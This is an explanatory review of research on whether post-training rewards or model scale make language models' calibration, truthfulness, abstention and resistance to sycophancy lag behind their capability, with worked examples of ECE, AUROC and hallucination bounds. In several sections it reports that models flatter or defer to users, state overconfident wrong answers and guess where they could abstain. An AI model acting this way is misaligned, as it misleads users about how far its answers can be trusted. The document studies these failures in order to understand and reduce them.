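# Do training rewards or scale separate language models' judgment from their capability?

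## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

A large language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D serve as a measure of its confidence. A researcher can check over many questions whether the options that get 80% are right about 80% of the time. Models that have had only their first round of training, on ordinary text, tend to do fairly well on this check. The chat assistants that developers build from them tend to do worse, even though they usually answer more of the questions correctly.

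Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran the check on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Before chat training, Alibaba's open model Qwen3 30B got 81.4% of the questions right, and the probabilities it gave to the options differed from how often those options were correct by 4.0 percentage points on average. The chat version got 83.2% right, with an average gap of 13.7 points. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.5% while the gap grew from 10.3 to 24.5 points.

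Some of this increase comes from the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the Qwen chat version the same plain prompt as the original model, the miss was 11.3 points, so roughly three quarters of the increase comes from the changed weights. Developers do several quite different things to turn a text predictor into an assistant, so comparing the original model with the chat version cannot test the popular explanation that training rewards changed the weights in this way.

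### From base model to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and any later training is called post-training.

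Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next, using the same loss on different text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines SFT as applying next-token prediction to pairs of prompts and responses, so that the model learns to follow instructions and format its answers well. The model is still learning by imitation, and nobody scores what it produces.

Preference training introduces scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and an algorithm such as PPO then makes tokens more probable when they lead to better scores than expected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses similar comparisons but skips the reward model. It maximises log σ(β log [r(preferred) / r(rejected)]), where r is a response's current probability divided by its probability at the start of DPO, σ is the logistic function and β sets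 the strength. The objective depends on how far the preferred response has gained on the rejected one. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that it does not depend on the absolute probability either response ends up with. DPO has no explicit reward, but its comparisons serve the same purpose, so it counts as a training reward here.

The last stage uses outcome rewards, a method often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). A program checks the final answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, and the response earns a reward only if it passes. The open recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) runs SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, as does *Olmo 3* (2025). Several open projects have released the weights after each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, each with base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints.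 Researchers can use these to vary the model size while holding the training stage fixed, or vice versa.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. It gets nine of the first ten right and six of the second ten, for a total of fifteen out of twenty. The model is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups.

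Now suppose that further training doesn't change any answers but raises the two confidence levels to 98% and 90%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the answers. The gaps are now 8 and 30 points, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.19.

The answers with higher confidence are still more likely to be right. This property is called discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Raising both confidence levels did not change their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.70. Two further cases show how much the measures can differ.

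| Twenty answers, fifteen right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90% (nine right), ten at 60% (six right) | 0 | 0.70 |
| The same answers at 98% and 90% | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| All twenty at 75% | 0 | 0.50 |
| The right answers at 65%, the wrong ones at 55% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The model in the third row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. Although the model in the fourth row is badly calibrated, a user who double-checked every answer with confidence below 60% would catch every error.

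Real chat models look more like the second row. Xie and colleagues tested five of them on seven tasks and found average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 and ECEs of 0.11 to 0.26. Training can also improve one measure while worsening the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks three reinforcement learning methods for improving calibration, and under all three ECE improved while AUROC got worse. A report that a training step "improved calibration" may therefore leave out a drop in AUROC.

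ECE values mean little outside the study that produced them, because they depend on how the answers are grouped and which answers are included. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compute ECE over all four options, while others use only the chosen answer. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, doesn't require grouping, but it mixes calibration with accuracy. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that across chat models it correlated 95.5% with accuracy, against 20.1% for a measure related to ECE. The difference in Brier score between a strong model and a weak one therefore mostly reflects their difference in capability.

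It also matters whether we measure confidence by token probabilities, by the confidence a model states in words (verbalized confidence), or by its hedging or refusal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and poorly on another.

### Why judgment is not one quantity

"Judgment" here means four measurable dispositions: calibration, truthfulness, resistance to sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), and appropriate abstention (declining to answer when the answer is unknown or the question has none). Wisdom, meaning skill at handling problems that have no clear answer, is broader than all of these.

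The four don't rise and fall together. Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, built from a dozen ordinary benchmarks, and correlated it with various safety measures. The correlation was +81% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was −67% on resistance to sycophancy, meaning that more capable models tended to defer more to the user's view. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones, but they show that the answer to "does judgment improve with capability?" can depend entirely on the test.

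Newer models show a similar split. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put 3,000 questions to fourteen models in August 2026. The questions concerned invented entities, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and values that the researchers had removed from a supplied document. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged on only 28% of them, the second-lowest rate, but its stated confidence was the second-best calibrated when it answered outright. Gemma 4 31B declined or hedged on 57% and had the worst calibration. A single score for "epistemic honesty" would hide this difference between restraint and calibration in the two models. However, fourteen models are too few to establish that restraint and calibration are independent, and the automatic labels for restraint agreed only moderately with human coders.

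Şenol and colleagues explain this with a distinction from psychology between monitoring, which is assessing what one knows, and control, which is acting on that assessment. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses a related pair from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how readily the judge gives one answer rather than the other. A model that almost never says "I don't know" may have good sensitivity but a badly placed criterion, which is probably much easier to fix than missing information.

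The components of judgment can themselves be divided. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise lie along separate directions in a model's activations, and that researchers can increase or decrease one without affecting the other. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's calibration depends on when it is measured. The model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began reasoning, but its confidence after finishing a chain of reasoning was the most useful for picking out good answers. A theory of what causes poor judgment could easily be right about overconfidence and wrong about flattery.

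### Three hypotheses

The incentive hypothesis is that post-training rewards, not scale, cause judgment to fall behind capability. Xie and colleagues make the clearest case for it. Pretraining and SFT minimise a loss that moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. PPO and similar algorithms instead keep adding probability to whatever earns more than the average reward, so over many updates even a slight advantage in reward can bring an output's probability close to 1. A simpler argument is that most benchmarks, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy. Developers are also unlikely to protect calibration if they don't measure it, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4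 was an exception, comparing calibration before and after RLHF.

The lag hypothesis holds that judgment trails capability by nature. Answering a question requires knowledge of the world. Judging whether the answer is right also requires information about the model itself, and no text written before a model existed describes that model's mistakes. The hypothesis has some precedent outside language models. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) cites work from 2017 in which the calibration of neural classifiers got worse with scale and training. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same negative correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy in base models (−66%) as in chat models, which counts against blaming sycophancy on rewards alone. The hypothesis has a weak form, in which judgment improves with scale but more slowly than capability, and a strong form, in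 which judgment gets worse. Evidence that base models become better calibrated as they grow would refute the strong form for calibration, but not the weak form.

According to the imitation hypothesis, the faults come from the training examples. People overstate their certainty and repeat popular errors, and a good predictor of human text will reproduce both. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention this as a possible reason models overstate their confidence in words. SFT can add to the problem if nearly all its demonstrations contain a fluent, definite answer, because the model then learns to answer whether or not it has the information to do so.

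*BaseCal* (2026) lists four specific mechanisms that researchers have proposed for overconfidence after post-training: overlap between the fine-tuning and pretraining data, bias in reward models, "preference collapse" (the model drops minority answers altogether), and loss of what the model learned in pretraining. Reward bias and preference collapse fit the incentive hypothesis, but data overlap and forgetting can occur without any reward.

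The three hypotheses make different predictions about three kinds of comparison.

| Hypothesis | (a) Base models of increasing size | (b) Successive stages, size fixed | (c) Only the reward changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Judgment keeps pace with capability | It holds up through SFT and drops under preference training or outcome rewards | Judgment changes with the reward |
| Lag | A gap is already there, and it widens | No particular stage causes a large drop | Little change |
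| Imitation | Faults common in the text appear, perhaps more faithfully in larger models | It drops at SFT, by an amount that depends on the demonstrations | Little change unless the examples change too |

All three could be partly true, and real results will be less clear-cut than the rows. Comparison (c) comes closest to an experiment because it changes only the suspected cause. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report one such test in *The Alignment Paradox*. They capped how far DPO can push the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one, and in Mistral-7B the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence fell by up to 35% compared with standard DPO. Another method, RLCR, adds a Brier-score reward for the model's stated confidence.

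But a reward for honest confidence might improve a model even if its overconfidence came from SFT or the pretraining text, so the improvement doesn't show that the original reward was the cause. To blame the original reward, an experimenter also has to show that a control model, trained only up to the reward stage, had better judgment.

### Post-training is not the same as rewards

SFT is post-training without a reward, so the claim that post-training separates judgment from capability is different from the claim that rewards do. Much of the evidence that people cite for the claim about rewards supports only the claim about post-training. This includes the Qwen and Gemma comparisons above, because the chat versions had been through more than one stage of post-training.

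Studies that separate the stages often find that SFT matters. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on example instructions and responses. Its calibration generally got worse, most of all with machine-written examples, and subsequent RLHF did not significantly worsen it further. At face value, this counts against the incentive hypothesis. However, the preference rankings came from GPT-4 rather than from people, and for RLHF the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. LoRA limited the damage to calibration in their own SFT runs, so it may partly explain why RLHF did no significant further harm.

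Laubrock tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Sensitivity fell on average after post-training, and in the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change came during SFT. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong, so the direction of the effect also varies.

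Xie and colleagues found that SFT improved calibration on Qwen3 4B, cutting the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO) on the same data made confidence less reliable. But their SFT used correct answers to the same tasks as the test, and it started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The result shows what next-token loss can do with correct labels, and it may not hold for ordinary SFT, which uses demonstrations of how an assistant should talk.

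The most detailed stage-by-stage count comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested the four checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence made up 0.28% of all answers in the base model, 1.16% after SFT, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR. Confident right answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6%, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a more useful measure. Dividing the figures puts that share at about 4% in the base model, 8% after SFT, 12% after DPO and 13% after RLVR. The exact figures call for some caution because this is a preprint and its tables are inconsistent about whether chat versions are more or less accurate than their base models. If the pattern holds up, SFT roughly doubled the error rate among confident answers before any reward training, and the two reward stages together then added slightly more than SFT had.

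## Why would next-token prediction produce calibrated models?

The only training signal in pretraining is the log loss on the next token, so if base models are calibrated, the calibration must be a by-product of that loss. A fairly good theory explains how this happens, but it covers only some kinds of questions. Under this theory, even a perfectly calibrated model can make many errors.

### Log loss as a proper scoring rule

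Suppose a model meets many questions with two possible next tokens, A and B, and A turns out to be correct 60% of the time. If the model gives A the probability q on all of them, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

At q = 0.7, the loss L is 0.6956 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). At q = 0.6 it is 0.6730, so the extra ten percentage points of confidence raise the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. The slope of L is (q − 0.6) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below 0.6 and positive above it, so the loss has a single minimum at the true frequency. The same holds for any other true frequency. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

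Many reasonable-looking scores don't reward a model most for giving the true probabilities. Suppose A is the correct token 60% of the time and B is correct otherwise, and the model gives A a probability of q. If the model earned, as points, the probability it had given to the correct token, its average score would be 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so the model would do best by claiming certainty. Log loss prevents this by penalizing confident errors heavily. Giving A a probability of 99% instead of 60% would raise the average loss by 1.18 nats, about fifty times the increase from giving it 70%.

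Training can bring the model's confidence to 60% without anyone supplying that figure. Just before producing a probability, a network computes a number called a logit, here ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is its confidence in A. When A is correct, the update pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − q, and when B is correct, down in proportion to q. At 70% confidence, ten typical questions give six upward pushes of 0.3 and four downward pushes of 0.7. These total 1.8 up and 2.8 down, so confidence falls until it equals the frequency with which A is correct.

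### Local loss optimality

This argument assumes that training can change a model's confidence on one set of questions without affecting its other predictions. In a real network, the same weights produce every prediction, and training reaches only an approximate minimum of the loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising a proper loss over a limited family of models can fail to produce calibration, even at the global minimum.

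Their counterexample is logistic regression on a single variable x. Examples of class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and examples of class 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve, which rises through the middle region, where the true probability is flat. A model that answered 50% everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but the curve has a lower loss, so fitting produces the curve instead.

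The problem is that anyone could still lower the loss by replacing the outputs in the middle region with 50%, without looking at x again. Błasiok and colleagues call this kind of replacement post-processing, and they prove that for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing lowers its expected loss. If the model is calibrated, the event happens in 70% of the cases where it outputs 70%, so no other output would give a lower expected loss on those cases. If it isn't calibrated, replacing each output with the frequency observed among the cases that received it lowers the loss. A model that meets this condition is locally loss-optimal, but it may still be far from the best possible predictor.

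The connection also holds approximately. Let ε be the smooth calibration error (a relative of ECE that doesn't sort answers into groups), and let G be the most that gentle post-processing can lower the squared loss. Then ε² ≤ G ≤ 2ε. In the running example, ε is 0.1, and changing 70% to 60% lowers the squared loss from 0.25 to 0.24, so G is 0.01, the smallest value the inequality allows. If gentle post-processing after training can lower the squared loss by less than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. Similar bounds hold for log loss.

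It is less certain whether large networks meet the condition. Simple post-processing amounts to adding a few layers, which a deep network can probably imitate with the layers it has, but logistic regression can't. If such post-processing could improve a deep network's predictions, further training should have made the same improvement. Błasiok and colleagues describe this part of the argument as informal and speculative.

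The improvement also has to be absent on new data, not just on the training data. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Language models often train on a very large body of text only once, which keeps the two losses close. The lag hypothesis's precedent from 2017, the worsening calibration of neural classifiers, may therefore have another explanation. The classifiers may have been overconfident because they had overfitted, in which case a base model that hasn't overfitted need not be overconfident.

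### From tokens to meanings

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, so token-level calibration is enough. Without the options, a model might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a full sentence, which splits the answer's probability among them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore define confidence by meaning in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample many responses to a question, group those that give the same answer, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 responses amount to Canberra, 13 to Sydney and 2 to Melbourne, the model is 70% confident in Canberra. Semantic calibration means, for example, that the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where the model has 70% confidence.

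Pretraining makes no use of these groups, so it is surprising that a base model is calibrated on them. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by extending local loss optimality to whole responses. Post-processing now means multiplying the probability of every string in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the group's share, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. By their Theorem 7, a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such adjustment lowers its log loss on them. This holds for any way of grouping the strings.

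Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each string in the largest group by 9/14, about 0.64, and then rescaling lowers the group's share to 60%. The strings within each group keep the same relative probabilities, so the average loss on the full response falls by the same 0.023 nats as in the two-token example.

The adjustment is difficult because a language model writes one token at a time and has to start adjusting with the first. For each candidate token, let g be the probability that the response will end up in the largest group if that token comes next. The adjustment multiplies the token's probability by 1 − (5/14)g. A first token that commits the response to Canberra has g = 1, so its factor is 0.64. One that commits it to Sydney has g = 0, so its factor is 1. "The" commits it to neither and leaves g at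 0.7, so its factor is 0.75. After rescaling, the probability of the Canberra token has fallen by a seventh, that of the Sydney token has risen by a third, and that of "The" is unchanged.

So the model can make the improvement only if it can work out, before writing anything, how its own answers would be distributed, though it doesn't have to know which answer is right. Working out the distribution seems easy enough for a question like the capital of Australia. But the final answer to a long mathematics problem depends on working that the model hasn't done yet, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration there.

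Only part of this argument has been proved. Theorem 7 proves the equivalence, and Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a small circuit added to the model could carry out the adjustment, provided that the model can supply its initial confidence and the values of g. Training might still fail to find that circuit, even though a network can represent it. The remaining step is an assumption that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy to learn. To support it, Nakkiran and colleagues cite a theorem from *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023). Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from them. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a different approach to prove a related result, that minimising next-token loss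 yields a model whose output is statistically hard to distinguish from its training text. Whether ordinary training on real text gets close enough to these minima is an empirical question.

### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). They sampled 50 responses to each of up to 10,000 questions per set. They prompted the models to answer with a word or phrase, a complete sentence or, for mathematics questions, a chain of reasoning followed by an answer.

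Nearly all the base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, with little difference between one-word and sentence answers. Among base models answering directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which served as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. This is evidence against the strong form of the lag hypothesis, at least for this kind of confidence. Studies using multiple-choice questions have found that base models become better calibrated as they grow, so the lack of a trend here may be specific to semantic calibration.

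Calibration got much worse when the models reasoned before answering. On the competition problems, the Qwen3 base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 when they answered directly and 0.20 to 0.23 when they reasoned first. The models were underconfident. On GSM8K, for example, the most common answer among the 50 responses was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of them than its accuracy would justify. This doesn't refute the incentive hypothesis, which is mainly meant to explain overconfidence, but it does show that models can lose their calibration without ever having received a reward.

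Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly in a further experiment. They trained a small LoRA adapter on each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of final answers that the original model would give. They repeated this for the three response styles, making fifteen cases. Where the adapter predicted the answers well, the original model also tended to be well calibrated. Most of the failures were chain-of-thought cases, so the correlation might partly reflect some other effect of reasoning. However, the smallest model was also poorly calibrated when it answered in sentences without reasoning, and its adapter predicted those answers poorly. This is a fairly demanding test of the theory because the adapter needs no answer key.

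Many of the instruct models (those with post-training for chat) were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. To see which training stage was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, as the incentive hypothesis predicts. A possible reason, according to the theory, is that SFT minimises log loss and DPO doesn't. The theory's reason for expecting calibration therefore doesn't apply after DPO or reinforcement learning, but this doesn't imply that calibration must fail.

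One lineage isn't enough to determine the role of SFT, especially since Huang and colleagues found that confident errors rose after SFT in Tülu 3. The theory helps explain why such studies disagree. Log loss produces calibration on questions like those in the training data. Xie and colleagues, who found that SFT helped, tested on the tasks they had trained on. Zhu and colleagues, who mostly found the opposite, tested on other questions, where the theory doesn't guarantee calibration.

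### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

A calibrated model can still make errors. For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that has learned how biographies read may still supply a date. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date has a probability of 1/365 and is right with a probability of 1/365, so the model is perfectly calibrated but wrong 364 times out of 365. Its uncertainty shows only when someone asks repeatedly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

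They prove a general version of this for base models, on the generous assumption that the training text contains no errors at all. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. Now use the model as a classifier. Give it a mixture, half training text and half errors drawn at random from E, and label a string "valid" if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of strings in E. If c is the share of strings that this classifier gets wrong, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

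error rate ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the share of the training text those strings make up.

The proof starts with twice the classifier's error rate, 2c, which equals the share of E above the threshold plus the share of training text below it. Every error above the threshold has a probability greater than 1/|E|, so the first share is at most the total probability the model assigns to those errors. The second share is at most δ plus the probability the model assigns to everything below the threshold. That probability is split between errors and valid strings, and the valid strings' part is at most |V|/|E|. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

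Log loss keeps δ small for much the same reason as before. If we multiply the probability of every string above the threshold by a factor s and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. So if δ isn't zero, some small change in s would lower the loss. Keeping δ small is a much weaker requirement than full calibration because it concerns only one threshold.

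The bound matters most for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. It estimates how much of the subject the data has missed, since a sample full of things seen only once probably comes from a population with many more that it never reached. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

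singleton rate − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays w is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the floor is about 18% minus δ. The result holds for any learning algorithm, so a larger network trained on the same examples can't escape it.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) established an earlier version of the theory, without questions or the option of saying "I don't know". The simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) agree with the theory. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the singleton rate, and deliberately miscalibrating the model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples cut hallucination by half in some cases.

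Language models make some errors even when the question contains all the information they need. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out and reliably gets it right. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a model that fits the task poorly, and a better model can remove them.

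Post-training can remove the birthday errors. A system that had a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. By the same inequality, a model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ. Teaching a model to abstain where the text would have supplied a guess therefore improves it while making it less calibrated in this sense, so a rise in δ after post-training isn't evidence of worse judgment. To show harm, a researcher has to find that the model's confidence has become a worse predictor of whether its answers are correct, or that the model guesses where it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame such guessing largely on the way benchmarks grade answers.

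### Truth, unfamiliar questions and stated confidence

Log loss fits a model to its training text, which may be wrong. If 30% of the passages that answer some question repeat a myth, the model with the lowest loss gives the myth a probability of 30%. This is why Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect their theory to hold on TruthfulQA, whose questions are about common misconceptions.

The guarantee also applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Language models aren't pretrained on TriviaQA questions alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training on a large and varied body of text makes a model behave as if it had been trained only on such questions. Their results suggest that this assumption holds for familiar kinds of questions and prompts. To be calibrated on each of several subjects, the model must also be able to tell them apart, or overconfidence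 on one can cancel out underconfidence on another. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long-form scientific questions, notes that earlier work had shown semantic calibration only for short, single-step answers.

Finally, the theory doesn't cover what a model writes about its own confidence. Semantic confidence is a statistic that a researcher computes from 50 responses. Training with log loss encourages a base model to write "I'm 90% sure" about as often as people do in similar passages, which needn't match how often the model is right. A base model can be well calibrated over 50 samples while stating a different birthday as fact in each one.

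## Does calibration improve as models grow?

If log loss makes base models calibrated, a small model should be about as well calibrated as a large one on any question where it can predict the spread of its own answers. Consistent with this, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and semantic calibration error when base models answered directly. But earlier studies found that larger models are better calibrated, which would suggest that calibration improves with capability.

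Calibration and capability could go together for different reasons. The training loss might keep models of every size calibrated, including the capable ones. ECE might fall because larger models get more answers right while their confidence stays the same. Or larger models' confidence might better separate right answers from wrong ones, which would raise their AUROC.

### Base models on multiple-choice questions

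The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, mainly on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. The prompt listed the options with letters, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. In almost all cases calibration improved with size. It also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA and on LogiQA, a logic test that was difficult for them.

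These results depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely. To use that option properly, a model has to judge whether each of the other options is right instead of only comparing them. The 52B model did better when the prompt proposed a single answer and asked whether it was true or false. It was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

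Zhu and colleagues looked at size in Pythia, a set of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in calibration. The effect of size varied by task:

- When the models predicted a random next token in held-out text of the kind they had trained on, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and changed little.
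- When they predicted the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, which tests factual recall, accuracy and calibration both improved more clearly with size.
- On MMLU, ECE fell with every increase in size, although accuracy stayed only slightly above chance.

Three other model families also improved steadily with size on most of these tests, but the original LLaMA models had some exceptions.

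Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4B model through its pretraining. On next-token prediction, ECE settled at a low level early on, while accuracy kept rising. This is good evidence that the loss produces calibration regardless of capability. On MMLU, accuracy again barely moved, while ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause, but Pythia has no later checkpoints to test this.

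### When training continues after pretraining

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) dispute the claims that larger pretrained models are better calibrated and that pretraining improves calibration. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) had given some support to the second claim. They found that two early pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, were calibrated on test data similar to their training data. On less similar data, the two models had calibration errors up to 3.5 times lower than the baselines.

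Chen and colleagues varied six factors, including model scale and the numbers of training examples, training steps and trainable weights. They found that confidence kept rising during training, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and concluded that models don't learn to become calibrated.

This conflicts less with the Anthropic result than it seems to. Chen and colleagues treated pretraining as one of their six factors, so the training they tracked must have come after it. Kadavath and colleagues mostly tested models with no training beyond pretraining. They also briefly tested an RLHF model, whose calibration looked very poor until they adjusted the temperature of its probabilities. Larger base models could well be better calibrated and still become overconfident when trained on a narrower task.

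The later stages of Zhu and colleagues' study support the same conclusion. They trained LLaMA-7B for three epochs (passes through the data) on equal-sized samples from two sets of instructions and responses: Alpaca, which a GPT model had generated from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers had written. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, perhaps because it had learned to follow the instructions in the prompt. Its calibration quickly got worse with further epochs. Alpaca harmed calibration more, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety, since its responses are much more similar in meaning. With LoRA, extra epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

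More training improved calibration during pretraining and harmed it during SFT, although neither stage involves a reward. The most likely explanation is that models overfit more easily when they see about 11,000 examples three times each than when they train on a large and varied body of text. If so, the benefit of "scale" comes from the data as well as the number of parameters.

The RLHF stage did no significant further harm to calibration, but it started from the model trained on Alpaca, whose calibration was already the most damaged and had less room to get worse. For this reason, and because of LoRA and the GPT-4 rankings, the result is weak evidence that rewards are harmless.

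### Lower ECE without self-knowledge

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right. Its ECE is 0.40. Now suppose a larger version also reports 90% every time but gets 85% right. Its ECE is 0.05, which most studies would count as good calibration. But its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC remains 0.5.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven small chat models from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA, and stated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 on both sets.

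| Qwen2.5 size | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

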